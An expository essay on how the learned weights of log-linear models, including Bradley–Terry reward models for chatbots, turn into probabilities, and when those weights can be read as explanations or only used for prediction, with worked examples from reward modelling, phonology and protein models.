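# When the learned weights of log-linear and reward models explain, and when they only predict

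## How a log-linear or reward model turns feature weights into probabilities

A log-linear model multiplies each number describing a case by a learned weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum into a probability. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medicine and the social sciences, is a log-linear model. So is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank baseball teams, soft drinks or scientific journals from pairwise comparisons. Developers of AI systems use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, which are networks that learn from people's choices between chatbot responses to give each response a single score. The developers then often train the chatbot to produce responses that score well.

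A weight can support one kind of explanation and not another, which is easy to miss because the weighted numbers simply add up. A positive weight on length, for example, might seem to mean that people like long answers, that a particular answer scored well because it was long, or that padding that answer would raise its score. Telling these claims apart starts with the arithmetic and with how training sets the weights.

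### The general form

Collins, in *Log-Linear Models*, a set of teaching notes on language processing, gives the standard definition. With w for the weights, it reads:

p(y|x) = exp(w·f(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ over all y′ of exp(w·f(x,y′))

- x is the input, such as a patient's record, the words of a sentence so far, or a prompt.
- y is one of a finite set of possible outputs, and p(y|x) is the probability of that output given the input.
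- f(x,y) is a list of features, numbers computed from the input and the output together. A feature may be a count, a length, or a 1 or 0 for whether some property holds.
- w is a list of weights, one for each feature, which training sets.
- w·f(x,y) is the score of y: each weight times its feature, added up. It can be any number, positive or negative.
- exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power of the score, which makes every score into a positive number.
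- Z(x) is the normalising term, the sum of those positive numbers over every possible output. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Collins illustrates the form by predicting the next word after a passage that ends "Hence, in any statistical". The scores are 5.6 for "model", 4.5 for "models", 1.5 for "is", 1.3 for "of" and −3.2 for "the". Their exponentials are about 270, 90, 4.5, 3.7 and 0.04. If those five words were the whole vocabulary, Z would be about 369, so "model" would get a probability of 73% and "models" 24%. A larger vocabulary would lower both probabilities, but "model" would stay about three times as probable as "models", because Z cancels out of their ratio, leaving exp(5.6 − 4.5), which is about 3.0.

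Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log p(y|x) = w·f(x,y) − log Z(x). The model is called "log-linear" because the first term is linear in the features and the second is the same for every y. However, Z(x) contains every weight in the model, which matters when fitting them.

### Two outcomes, then two responses

Suppose that there are only two possible outputs, 1 and 0, with scores s₁ and s₀. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(s₁) gives

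p(1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₀))) = σ(s₁ − s₀)

where σ is the logistic function. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 2 into 0.88 and a difference of −2 into 0.12. Ordinary logistic regression sets the features of output 0 to zero, so that s₀ vanishes and s₁ is the log-odds of output 1, the logarithm of p/(1−p). One more unit of a feature adds that feature's weight to the log-odds. Goldwater and Johnson (2003), in *Learning OT Constraint Rankings Using a Maximum Entropy Model*, list logistic regression as one member of the log-linear family, next to hidden Markov models and Boltzmann networks.

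Now let the input be a prompt with two responses, A and B, and let the output be the one that a person picks. Each response has its own features, and the same formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·f(A) − w·f(B)) = σ(w·(f(A) − f(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with features. It is logistic regression in which the inputs are differences between the features of two responses.

Bradley and Terry published the original model in 1952, though Zermelo had proposed it in 1929. Cattelan's review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes it as using no features, only one free number per object, its "worth". The probability of a win depends on the difference between two worths. This works well when there are few objects and many comparisons. For example, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, cite a public arena that ranked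 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In the data for a reward model, however, annotators have usually compared each response just once, and the model also has to score responses that nobody has compared. It therefore has to compute the worth of a response from its features. According to Sun and colleagues, Springall took this step in 1973 by making worth a weighted sum of covariates (another word for features).

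The formula uses only the differences between two responses, so whatever they share cancels out. Goldwater and Johnson found an example in the choice between two plural endings in Finnish. Their features counted how often each candidate form broke each of 11 rules of sound structure, and earlier researchers had used those counts to sort the word stems into 22 classes. Subtracting one candidate's counts from the other's left only eight classes. The words for "neighbour" and "minister" had different counts but the same differences between candidates, so they were the same case for learning.

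The zero point of the score cancels too. Cattelan notes that two judges can make the same choices even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Reward models allow even more freedom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, shows that adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, even if that amount differs from prompt to prompt. We therefore can't judge whether a response is good from a score of 1.8 alone, but we can compare that score with those of other responses to the same prompt.

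### A small reward model

A reward model might have three features. The first is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 1.2. The second is the response's length in hundreds of words, with a weight of 0.3. The third is 1 if the response has headings and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 0.5. Response A is correct and 200 words long, with no headings. Response B is wrong and 500 words long, with headings.

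| Feature | Weight | A | B | A minus B | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1.2 |
| Length (hundreds of words) | 0.3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | −0.9 |
| Headings | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total score | | 1.8 | 2.0 | | −0.2 |

A scores 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 and B scores 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The difference is −0.2, and σ(−0.2) is 0.45, so the model gives A a 45% chance of being preferred. It slightly favours B, the wrong answer, although correctness has by far the largest weight. The last column shows how much each feature contributes to the difference. Correctness contributes +1.2, which favours A, while length and headings contribute −0.9 and −0.5, which favour B.

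### How fitting sets the weights

These weights came out of thin air. In practice a developer chooses them by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the weights that give the highest probability to the choices people actually made. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood L, the sum of log p(y|x) over the training examples. Its slope with respect to a single weight turns out to be simple. The score w·f(x,y) contributes the value of feature k in the output that occurred. The term log Z(x) contributes the average value of feature k over all possible outputs, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Collins derives the result in an appendix:

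slope of L for weight k = (observed total of feature k) − (total of feature k that the model expects)

Suppose people compare a response like A with a response like B 100 times and pick A 60 times. The chosen responses include 60 correct ones and 40 with headings, and their total length, in hundreds of words, is 60 × 2 + 40 × 5 = 320. The model above gives A a probability of 0.45, so the expected totals are 45 correct responses, 55 with headings, and a length of 365. Subtracting the expected totals from the observed ones gives slopes of +15 for correctness, −15 for headings, and −45 for length. Steps uphill raise the weight on correctness and lower the other two until the model gives A a probability of 0.60, where the expected and observed totals match.

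For any data with a best set of weights, the log-likelihood has zero slope with respect to every weight at that point, so the model's expected total for each feature exactly matches the observed total. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, a tutorial on log-linear models that label whole sequences, add that the log-likelihood is concave. It therefore has no lower peaks, and any method that keeps increasing it ends at the best fit.

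In *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing*, Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra (1996) started instead from the feature totals. Their example was a translator who renders the English word "in" as one of five French phrases. They required the model to match how often each chosen feature occurs in a sample of the translator's choices. Because very many distributions meet such requirements, Berger and his colleagues proposed taking the most uniform one, which they argued assumes nothing beyond the required facts. That distribution has the log-linear form and is also the maximum-likelihood fit. Each weight in this derivation is a Lagrange multiplier, a number attached to one requirement when all the others must hold too.

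There is one equation per feature, but every equation contains all the weights, because the model's probabilities depend on all of them. Starting from the original weights in the example of 100 comparisons, raising only the weight on length from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the score difference from −0.2 to −0.5 and A's probability from 0.45 to 0.38. The expected number of chosen responses with headings rises from 55 to about 62, although the weight on headings has not changed. Returning to 55 by changing only the weight on headings would require cutting it from 0.5 to 0.2. Berger and colleagues describe fitting routines that adjust one weight at a time, and such routines have to go through all the weights repeatedly until every weight has settled.

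The data constrain the weights jointly. A weight of 0.5 on headings is the value that makes the model's expected headings total match the total in the data, given the weights on length and correctness. It does not measure how often responses with headings win, and it would usually change if the model included other features. Each weight can be solved for separately only in special data, for instance when the two responses in every comparison differ in a single feature. Even together, the equations can leave the weights undetermined. *Learning from aggregated data with a maximum entropy model* (2022) notes that its own log-linear model has a unique best distribution, which more than one set of weights can produce.

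Developers rarely stop at pure maximum likelihood. Collins gives the reason with a three-word phrase that occurs once in the training text, where no other word follows the first two. The fit improves for as long as the weight on that phrase grows, so the best weight is infinite. Cattelan reports the same trouble with a player who wins every match. The usual cure is a ridge penalty, which subtracts (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights from the log-likelihood, with λ setting its strength. The slope then has an extra term, −λ times the weight, and at the new optimum

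observed total − expected total = λ × weight

The model now misses each total by an amount proportional to the weight on that feature, measured in the feature's own units. If the weights 1.2, 0.3 and 0.5 had come from a fit with λ = 10, the model's expected totals for the winners would be lower than the totals in the data by 12 correct responses, 300 words and 5 responses with headings.

A ridge penalty amounts to a prior belief that each weight is near zero, expressed as a bell curve with variance 1/λ. Goldwater and Johnson point out that the fitted weights stay the same as long as the number of examples times that variance stays the same. Adding more data of exactly the same kind under the same penalty therefore changes the weights, generally making them larger. Sutton and McCallum remark that changing the variance by up to a factor of ten often has little effect on the final model's accuracy.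 A range of penalties may therefore predict about equally well but give weights of noticeably different sizes, which makes the weights harder to interpret.

### When the features are learned too

In the small reward model a person chose the features before any fitting began. A neural reward model learns them. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced. The network reads the prompt and the response and computes a hidden state h, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The final layer, the reward head, then computes

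r = w·h + b

where r is the reward, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. This is the same weighted sum as before with h in the place of f. The constant b is the same for both responses and cancels in every comparison. Sun and colleagues note that many developers put a small network between the language model's representation and the score. Such a network typically ends in a linear layer as well, and h is then the input to that layer.

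For each training pair, the developer maximises the logarithm of σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which Zhao describes as "logistic regression on reward differences". Each training step alters the weights in the head. But when the developer trains the whole network, each step also alters the millions or billions of parameters that compute h, so the features change while their weights are being fitted.

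Feature matching still partly holds when the features are themselves neural networks. *Neural Markov Logic Networks* (2019) derives the conditions for a related family of log-linear models. Once training has converged, each feature's observed total still equals its expected total. In addition, a small change to the parameters inside a feature would shift its average value by the same amount in the data and under the model. For reward models, this is best taken as an idealisation. Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training a network reaches the overall best fit, and penalties or early stopping also keep these equalities from holding exactly.

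Even a perfect match would be less informative here than in the small model, where the matched totals are the numbers of correct answers, words and headings. These totals are sums of individual coordinates of h, such as the 512th, and nobody has defined what those coordinates measure. Researchers have tried to rewrite h in terms that people can name, using sparse autoencoders and other tools, but they assign the names after training and need separate evidence that the names are accurate.

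### Three questions about a score difference of −0.2

Zhao gives an example of how little we can learn from one preference label. A rater compares two answers to a medical prompt and picks the one that is cautious and open about uncertainty over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same rater would pick. A reward model fills those gaps with weights that fit many such labels at once. Someone who then looks at the weights +1.2, −0.9 and −0.5 may be asking any of three questions.

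The question of why the model scored B above A is about the model's computation, which we can inspect. An answer can be right even if the model is badly wrong about people.

Questions about the process that produced the data are, in this case, questions about the annotators, such as whether they care about headings and how much compared with correctness. The model is only evidence about this, and we can't tell from the formula alone even where the 45% comes from. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by supposing that each response has a fixed value and that annotators differ in their biases, so 45% is the share of annotators who would pick A. They add that the same formula can be derived by assuming the randomness is in the comparison itself.

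If B lost its headings but stayed at 500 words, its score would be 1.5, and the model's probability for A would rise from 0.45 to 0.57. Whether real annotators would switch to A depends on whether headings affected their choices or only tended to occur with something that did.

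## Deciding whether the weights have to explain anything

Many users of a log-linear model don't need to answer any of these questions. Suppose a company generates eight responses to each prompt and shows its customer the one with the highest score. The company needs the best response to score highest, and any weights that achieve this will do. But a researcher who uses the same model to claim that people like headings is making a claim about a weight. Interpreting a weight requires far more evidence than making a prediction, so it helps to settle which case applies before checking anything else.

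### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians have argued about this choice for decades. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided the profession into two cultures. In the first, statisticians assume that a particular random process generated the data and estimate its parameters. In the second, they treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts well. He complained that statisticians relied almost entirely on the first approach, which had led to "irrelevant theory, questionable conclusions" and kept them away from interesting problems.

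Logistic regression is used in both cultures. An epidemiologist who reads the weight on smoking as a fact about lung disease is working in the first culture. A bank might use the same formula to rank loan applications and check only how often the ranking was right, which places it in the second. Developers of reward models took their formula from the first culture but mostly use it for prediction, as in the second.

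The journal printed several replies. Cox, in *Comment*, called the critique partly a caricature, though one with enough truth to provoke thought. He also objected that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those that produced the data, such as what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used fewer X-rays. More data of the original kind can't test such predictions. Chatbot developers face the same problem when they train against a reward model, because the chatbot's responses drift away from the ones that annotators compared. Efron, in another reply, contrasted the post office, which is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, with a doctor who had collected data on hepatitis partly to understand the disease.

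Twenty years later, Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, recalled that the profession had responded with slight optimism, some scepticism and a lot of disbelief. They think the profession faces the same choice again because of the success of deep learning.

### How a wrong model can predict better than the true one

The aims of explaining and predicting can conflict because the true model doesn't always predict best. Shmueli shows why in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts: noise that no model can remove, bias from using the wrong formula, and variance from estimating the weights on limited data. Someone who wants to explain tries to remove the bias, while a forecaster tries to minimise the total and will accept some bias if doing so removes more variance.

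Linear regression with two features gives an exact condition. Let β be the true weight of the second feature and σ² the variance of the noise. Let S be the variation in the second feature that the first can't account for, summed over the sample. Leaving out the second feature then gives better predictions on average whenever

β² × S < σ²

Suppose β is 0.2, σ² is 4, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. With 50 cases, S is about 50 and the left side is 0.04 × 50 = 2, so the smaller model predicts better even though the second feature matters. With 200 cases, the left side is 8 and the true model predicts better. But if the two features have a correlation of 0.8, S falls from 200 to 72 and the left side to 2.9, so the smaller model again predicts better. Shmueli lists four conditions that favour the smaller model, all consistent with the formula: noisy data, small weights on the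 omitted features, correlated features, and small samples.

The inequality holds exactly when the true weight is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. In the example with 50 cases, the standard error is 0.28, and the estimated weight would have the wrong sign about 24% of the time. So when the true model predicts worse than a smaller one, its formula may be right, but some of its estimated weights are too noisy to interpret.

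The condition is specific to linear regression, but the trade-off is general. Adding a ridge penalty to a log-linear model makes the same trade-off by pulling every weight towards zero. A developer who chooses features and penalties by predictive accuracy may therefore leave out features people care about, or shrink the weights on them. A feature's absence from a model built this way is poor evidence that it doesn't matter.

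### Uses in which the weights are only a means

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng wanted a computer to learn a task, such as driving on a motorway, by watching an expert. They assumed that the expert was maximising a reward equal to a sum of known features with unknown weights. The features included which lane the car was in and whether it hit another car.

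The expected reward of any way of driving is the sum of each weight times the expected long-run total of its feature. If the learner's totals match the expert's, their expected rewards match too, whatever the weights are. Suppose the expert's totals are 9.0 for keeping right and 1.0 for tailgating, and the learner's are 8.8 and 1.1. If the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, as Abbeel and Ng assumed, the learner's expected reward differs from the expert's by at most 0.2.

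Abbeel and Ng's algorithm first finds the weights under which the expert beats every driving policy tried so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list, and repeats both steps until the margin is small. Each round discards the previous round's weights. They proved that the result performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, although the algorithm may never recover that function. In a driving simulator, it imitated several driving styles, including deliberately hitting other cars.

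The guarantee covers only the conditions in which the expert drove and the features on the list. If the motorway gains a lane or the car gets new brakes, the old totals may no longer be achievable or desirable, and we would need the expert's real weights to work out what the expert would do.

For reward models, Sun and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't even need the probabilities. They require only what they call order consistency, which means that the truly better of two responses gets the higher score. Any increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies this. If we multiply the scores in the small reward model by ten, A scores 18 and B scores 20. B still ranks higher, but the model's probability for A drops from 0.45 to 0.12.

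This is enough for a system that generates several responses and keeps the best, one of the settings that Sun and colleagues name, but not for every use of a reward model. Suppose that one chatbot's responses all score 1.0, while half of another's score 0 and half score 1.8. The first has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.9. Squaring every score keeps the responses in the same order but gives the second chatbot the higher average, 1.62 against 1.0. Training a chatbot to raise its average score therefore depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

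Sun and colleagues also propose a replacement for the Bradley–Terry model. They train an ordinary classifier on single responses, labelled as chosen or rejected, and use its log-odds as the reward. They compare the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, with six base language models and two datasets, and conclude that the classifier is an effective alternative. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to beat a random opponent, not the Bradley–Terry score, so its weights can differ from those of a Bradley–Terry model even when both rank responses identically.

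They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with annotators will usually agree with the true order too, but the guarantee is weak given the accuracy it requires. In one version, the model has to match annotators on 99.75% of pairs, and the annotators have to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The theorem then guarantees the correct order for slightly under 75% of pairs. Real preference data are much noisier than this, so developers have to rely on measured performance.

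### What to report instead of weights

Someone who uses a model only for its predictions should report how well it predicts held-out comparisons, meaning those not used to fit it. Holding out whole prompts is safest, because otherwise the fitting data may include other responses to the same prompts.

Held-out pair accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice people made. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.69. A calibration curve groups comparisons by predicted probability and plots how often the favoured response won in each group. When the model gives the favoured response about a 70% chance of winning, that response should win about 70% of the time.

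We can apply the first two measures to new comparisons between a response like A and a response like B, in which people again pick A 60 times out of 100:

| Model's probability for A | Pair accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 40% | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 1.23 |

The last two models make the same choices, so they have the same accuracy and are equally good if the developer only wants to pick a response. If the developer also wants to send close calls to a human reviewer, the third model is useless, because it treats a close call as nearly certain. A calibration curve would show this as a point at 95% with a height of 60%. Calibration isn't enough either, because a model that outputs 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the two responses is random, but it can't be used to pick the better response.

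Pair accuracy should also be compared with the highest accuracy a model could reach. Sun and colleagues calculate how often annotators label a pair correctly if their reliability grows with the true difference between the responses. In the paper's examples, this rate ranges from 67% to 84%, depending on how discerning the annotators are and how much the responses vary. At the low end, a perfect reward model would agree with only 67% of held-out labels, so 65% accuracy would be excellent.

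### A field in which the weights are the theory

Linguists who study sound patterns use the same formula for nearly the opposite purpose. English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and that "bnick" could not, although they have heard neither. Hayes and Wilson (2008), in *A Maximum Entropy Model of Phonotactics and Phonotactic Learning*, set out to describe that knowledge and how people acquire it. Their grammar is a list of constraints, such as "no consonant at the end of a word", each with a weight of zero or more. The features count violations, as they did for the Finnish plurals, and their weighted sum is a penalty that lowers a word's probability. In their toy example, the constraint against final consonants has a weight of 2.0 and the one against initial vowels has a weight of 3.0. Before normalising, a word that breaks neither constraint gets a value of 1.00, one with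 a final consonant gets 0.14, and one with an initial vowel gets 0.05.

A weight in a MaxEnt grammar is supposed to represent something about a speaker. In the talk notes *Some remarks on MaxEnt grammars*, Hayes (2018) defends each part of the formula in those terms. The weights reflect how much different factors matter, and exponentiation reflects the fact that it takes a lot of evidence to approach certainty. For example, lowering a probability from 50% to 49% takes a penalty of 0.04, while lowering it from 1% to 0.001% takes 6.92.

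The main rival, Optimality Theory, ranks constraints instead of weighting them. The highest-ranked constraint that distinguishes two candidates decides between them, regardless of the lower ones. If weights add up, several weak constraints can together outweigh a strong one.

Fitting ordinary language data has not always distinguished additive weights from a ranking. Goldwater and Johnson fitted five constraints on tongue position in Wolof, a West African language, and got weights of 33.89, 17.00, 10.00, 3.53 and 0.41. Each weight exceeds the sum of all those below it, so the additive model behaves exactly like a ranking as long as no word breaks a constraint twice. Two violations of the second constraint would carry a total penalty of 34.00, just outweighing one violation of the first. The weights put the constraints in the same order as an earlier ranking model, which added noise to the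 ranks to allow for variation.

The two models also performed about equally well on the Finnish plurals. For the most evenly split class of stems, where speakers used the more common ending 50.5% of the time, the ranking model predicted 58.0% and the additive model 55.3%. For another class, the actual figure was 82.1%, and the models predicted 81.6% and 80.5%, respectively. Goldwater and Johnson tested the Wolof model on the forms they trained it on and compared the Finnish predictions with the training data, so none of these figures measures performance on new words.

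Hayes and Wilson borrow an argument from Chomsky and Halle for why such fits can't settle the matter. The words a child hears are consistent with a rule that allows only one consonant, "r", after the initial "b" in words like "brick", and with a rule that also allows "l". Only the second rule matches what speakers know, and telling the two apart requires an invented word like "blick".

### Testing whether penalties add up

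Breiss and Albright (2020), in *Cumulative markedness effects and (non-)linearity in phonotactics*, invented languages that each had 32 words of four sounds. One pattern was that a word's consonants were both nasal (m, n) or both not (p, t), and the other was that its vowels were both front (i, e) or both back (u, o). "Potu" follows both patterns, "poti" breaks the vowel pattern, "ponu" breaks the consonant pattern, and "poni" breaks both.

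Five groups of students listened to versions in which 0%, 6.25%, 12.5%, 18.75% or 25% of the words broke each pattern. No group heard a word that broke both. The students then rated 48 new words from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted the language. Breiss and Albright analysed the ratings of 329 people.

In the group that heard no exceptions, the average ratings, estimated from a regression, were 70 for words that followed both patterns, 61 for words that broke the vowel pattern, 44 for words that broke the consonant pattern, and 35 for words that broke both. The separate penalties of 9 and 26 points add up to the penalty for breaking both (70 − 9 − 26 = 35). In the group with the most exceptions, the four ratings were 62, 62, 49 and 40. Breaking the vowel pattern alone did not lower the rating, but breaking it together with the consonant pattern lowered the rating 9 points more than breaking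 the consonant pattern alone. This extra penalty grew significantly with the share of exceptions.

One explanation is that the students had noticed that words like "poni" were missing. To test this, a second experiment with 71 people added two such words, the number expected by chance. The extra penalty did not change detectably. However, when this group was analyzed together with the comparable group from the first experiment, the penalty itself had a 95% interval from −22 to +5, so these two groups alone don't establish that it exists.

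An additive grammar can penalize two violations more than independence would predict, because its weights add up on the log-odds scale. In the version Breiss and Albright used, each word competes with a "no such word" option that has its own weight. If that weight is 5 and each violation adds a penalty of 3, a word with one violation has an 88% chance of acceptance. Treating two violations as independent would give 78%, but the model gives only 27%, because their combined penalty of 6 exceeds the weight of 5.

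Breiss and Albright treated a rating of 62 as a 62% chance of acceptance and fitted five models to the averages. These are the results for the group with the most exceptions, and each model's total squared error over all five groups. The "extra penalty" column shows how far the rating for breaking both patterns falls below the rating expected from subtracting the two separate penalties.

| | Neither broken | Vowels only | Consonants only | Both | Extra penalty | Total error |
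|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 62 | 49 | 40 | 9 | |
| Maximum entropy | 64 | 60 | 47 | 42 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Maximum entropy without "no such word" | 58 | 56 | 50 | 48 | 0 | 0.077 |
| Noisy weights | 76 | 51 | 51 | 35 | −9 | 0.126 |
| Weights without exponentiation | 100 | 63 | 50 | 38 | −25 | 0.564 |
| Noisy ranking | 100 | 55 | 42 | 32 | −35 | 0.644 |

The maximum-entropy model had by far the smallest error. Breiss and Albright concluded that it captured the students' behaviour well, but the figures support a narrower conclusion. The last two models failed mainly because they gave every fully conforming word a 100% chance of acceptance. That accounts for nearly all their error and has little to do with how penalties combine. The paper's text also ranks the model without the "no such word" option below the one with noisy weights, although its error was smaller.

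More importantly, the winning model hardly reproduces the extra penalty. It fits four averages per group with three weights, so only the way the two penalties combine can test it. In the group with the most exceptions, it reproduced 1 point of the 9-point extra penalty. Breaking the vowel pattern alone didn't lower ratings in that group, so the model's prediction is 49 whether the penalties are added on the rating scale or the log-odds scale. The tipping mechanism requires conforming words to have a chance of acceptance near 100%, but the students rated them between 62 and 70.

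Breiss and Albright dropped the model comparison from a later version of the paper. There they say that the results are consistent with maximum entropy but do not uniquely support it, and that ratings are not probabilities. The additive form may still be right, given how uncertain the extra penalty is in any one group. But a total error of 0.006 would have looked like strong support for it if nobody had checked the particular comparison the theory depended on.

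### What predictive success can show about a weight

Testing a model on held-out data can therefore rule out reading its weights as evidence about people, but it can't confirm that reading. If the model does no better on new data than a model with no features, its weights probably reflect accidents of the sample used to fit it.

A model with low accuracy has not necessarily failed in this sense. If annotators are so inconsistent that even a perfect model would reach only 67% accuracy, a large dataset can still be enough to estimate some weights precisely. An applicant rejected by a bank is entitled to the actual reason, so the weights in the bank's model matter even if its predictions are very inaccurate.

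Accurate predictions on held-out data don't validate any single weight. When people compare responses like A and B, they pick A 60% of the time. Weights of 1.2 on correctness, 0.1 on length and 0.495 on headings give A that probability. So does a weight of −0.135 on length, with zero on correctness and headings. Both models will predict further A–B comparisons equally well, but the first model's weights suggest that people value correctness, while the second's suggest that they only dislike long answers.

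The same problem occurs in realistic datasets, even though they are more varied. Mullainathan and Spiess refitted a lasso (a regression that sets many weights to zero) on different parts of one housing dataset and got similar accuracy from different sets of features. High accuracy can even come from a formatting error in a preference dataset. To support a particular weight, we need comparisons in which that weight makes a difference, such as pairs of responses identical except for their headings.

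### Are linear models interpretable by nature?

Those who do need an explanation often choose a linear or log-linear model because they assume its weights will provide one. Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that linear models aren't automatically easier to interpret than neural networks. A person can't work through a model with thousands of weights in a reasonable time, however simple its formula. The features may also be so heavily processed that nobody can say what they mean, and developers often need such features to make a linear model as accurate as a network. Lipton also warned that a feature's weight depends on which other features the model includes. The weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk might be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

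In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin defended models that people can read directly. She argued that an explanation added to a complicated model afterwards can't match the model everywhere, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. A sufficiently simple model is its own faithful explanation. One of her examples is a scoring system for the risk of reoffending that adds up a few whole-number points for things like age and past arrests. She also disputed the common belief that simple models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features.

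Rudin and Lipton disagree less about linear models than their titles suggest. Rudin asks that an interpretable model use few, meaningful features and constraints suited to the subject, which would exclude most of the models that Lipton criticises. They differ more in the question each is asking. Rudin's faithfulness concerns how the model reached its score, which a short list of points explains completely. Lipton's flu example concerns what we can learn about the world from a weight. A short list doesn't prevent mistakes there, because leaving out age can reverse the sign of the weight on vaccination.

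With its thousands of weights on unnamed coordinates, a typical reward head does badly by either standard.

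## Finding which weights the data fix and which are arbitrary

Anyone interpreting a weight should first check that the data determine it. In many log-linear models, infinitely many sets of weights give exactly the same probabilities. More data can't help choose between them, so the set the software prints depends on a convention, a penalty or the starting point of the fit. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the probabilities determine it uniquely.

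The check is to list every change of weights that leaves all the probabilities the same, then report only what those changes can't alter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general theory for rewards in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In their theory, a source of data determines a reward "up to" a set of transformations. The source is good enough for a given purpose if none of those transformations affects the result, so an arbitrary weight may do no harm.

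In a log-linear model with fixed features, the probabilities depend on the weights only through differences in score between outputs for the same input. In the small reward model, A minus B was +1 for correctness, −3 for length and −1 for headings. If people pick A 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.405, so

w(correct) − 3 × w(length) − w(headings) = 0.405

This is one equation with three unknowns, so very different weights could predict the 60% equally well. A million more comparisons of the same kind would only make the 0.405 more precise, but pairs that differ only in headings and pairs that differ only in length would supply the two missing equations. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *The Missing Coefficients*, for a method that estimates how much a user cares about several reward scores. They show that comparisons contain no direct information about any direction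 in weight space that is at right angles to all the observed differences.

To run this check on real data, one can compute the rank of a table of feature differences that has one row per comparison. The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others. If it is lower than the number of features, as happens when one feature duplicates another, the data leave at least one weight undetermined. The software will usually still report a value for that weight. A ridge penalty gives a weight of zero to a feature that never differs within a pair, and Shen and colleagues' prior gives every weight an equal share before any feedback arrives, but neither value is evidence about the user.

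### Models with a set of weights for each class

Consider a company that sorts customer messages into "billing", "technical" and "other". Its model has one weight per class for whether a message mentions a price. Adding the same number to all three weights raises all three scores equally, and the normalising term cancels the change. With many features, we can add any one vector to every class's weights. These four rows therefore describe the same model:

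| Convention | Billing | Technical | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Other" as reference | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "Billing" as reference | 0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Sum to zero | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

The weight for "technical" can be positive, zero or negative. If the three classes are equally likely without a price, mentioning a price changes their probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%, so the chance of "technical" falls even though two of the rows give it a positive weight. The data determine only the differences between the classes' weights. The weights for "billing" and "technical" are always 1.0 apart, which means that mentioning a price multiplies the odds of "billing" against "technical" by 2.7. A software report that a weight is "significant" refers to its difference from the reference class, so the result could change with a different reference class.

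A ridge penalty on all three weights selects the sum-to-zero row, because that row has the smallest sum of squares (2.0, against 2.75 as fitted). But if a developer sets one class's weight to zero before penalising the other two, the choice of reference class affects the predictions. Weights that give the same probabilities have a sum of squares of 5.0 with "other" as the reference and 2.0 with "technical", so the penalty favours different models in the two fits.

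### Gauge freedom in models of proteins

Physicists call this redundancy gauge freedom and a convention that removes it a gauge. Gauge freedom matters in practice for Potts models, which are log-linear models that biologists fit to families of related proteins. In the aligned sequences, each position holds one of 21 symbols (20 amino acids or a gap). The model has a weight called a field for each symbol at each position, and a weight called a coupling for each pair of symbols at each pair of positions. Ekeberg, Hartonen and Aurell (2014), in *Fast pseudolikelihood maximization for direct-coupling analysis of protein structure*, used the couplings to predict which positions are close together in the folded protein. The reasoning is that a mutation can make up for a harmful one nearby, so nearby positions tend to change together. Their method fits a multi-class logistic regression for each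 position and has the same redundancy.

Rizzato, Coucke and colleagues (2019), in *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models*, list the changes to the weights that leave every probability unchanged. Any part of a coupling that depends on only one of the two symbols can move into that symbol's field, and constants can be added or removed. As a result, only 400 of the 441 couplings for a pair of positions are free. For symbols a and a′ at one position and b and b′ at the other, the probabilities determine the contrast J(a,b) − J(a,b′) − J(a′,b) + J(a′,b′), where J is the coupling.

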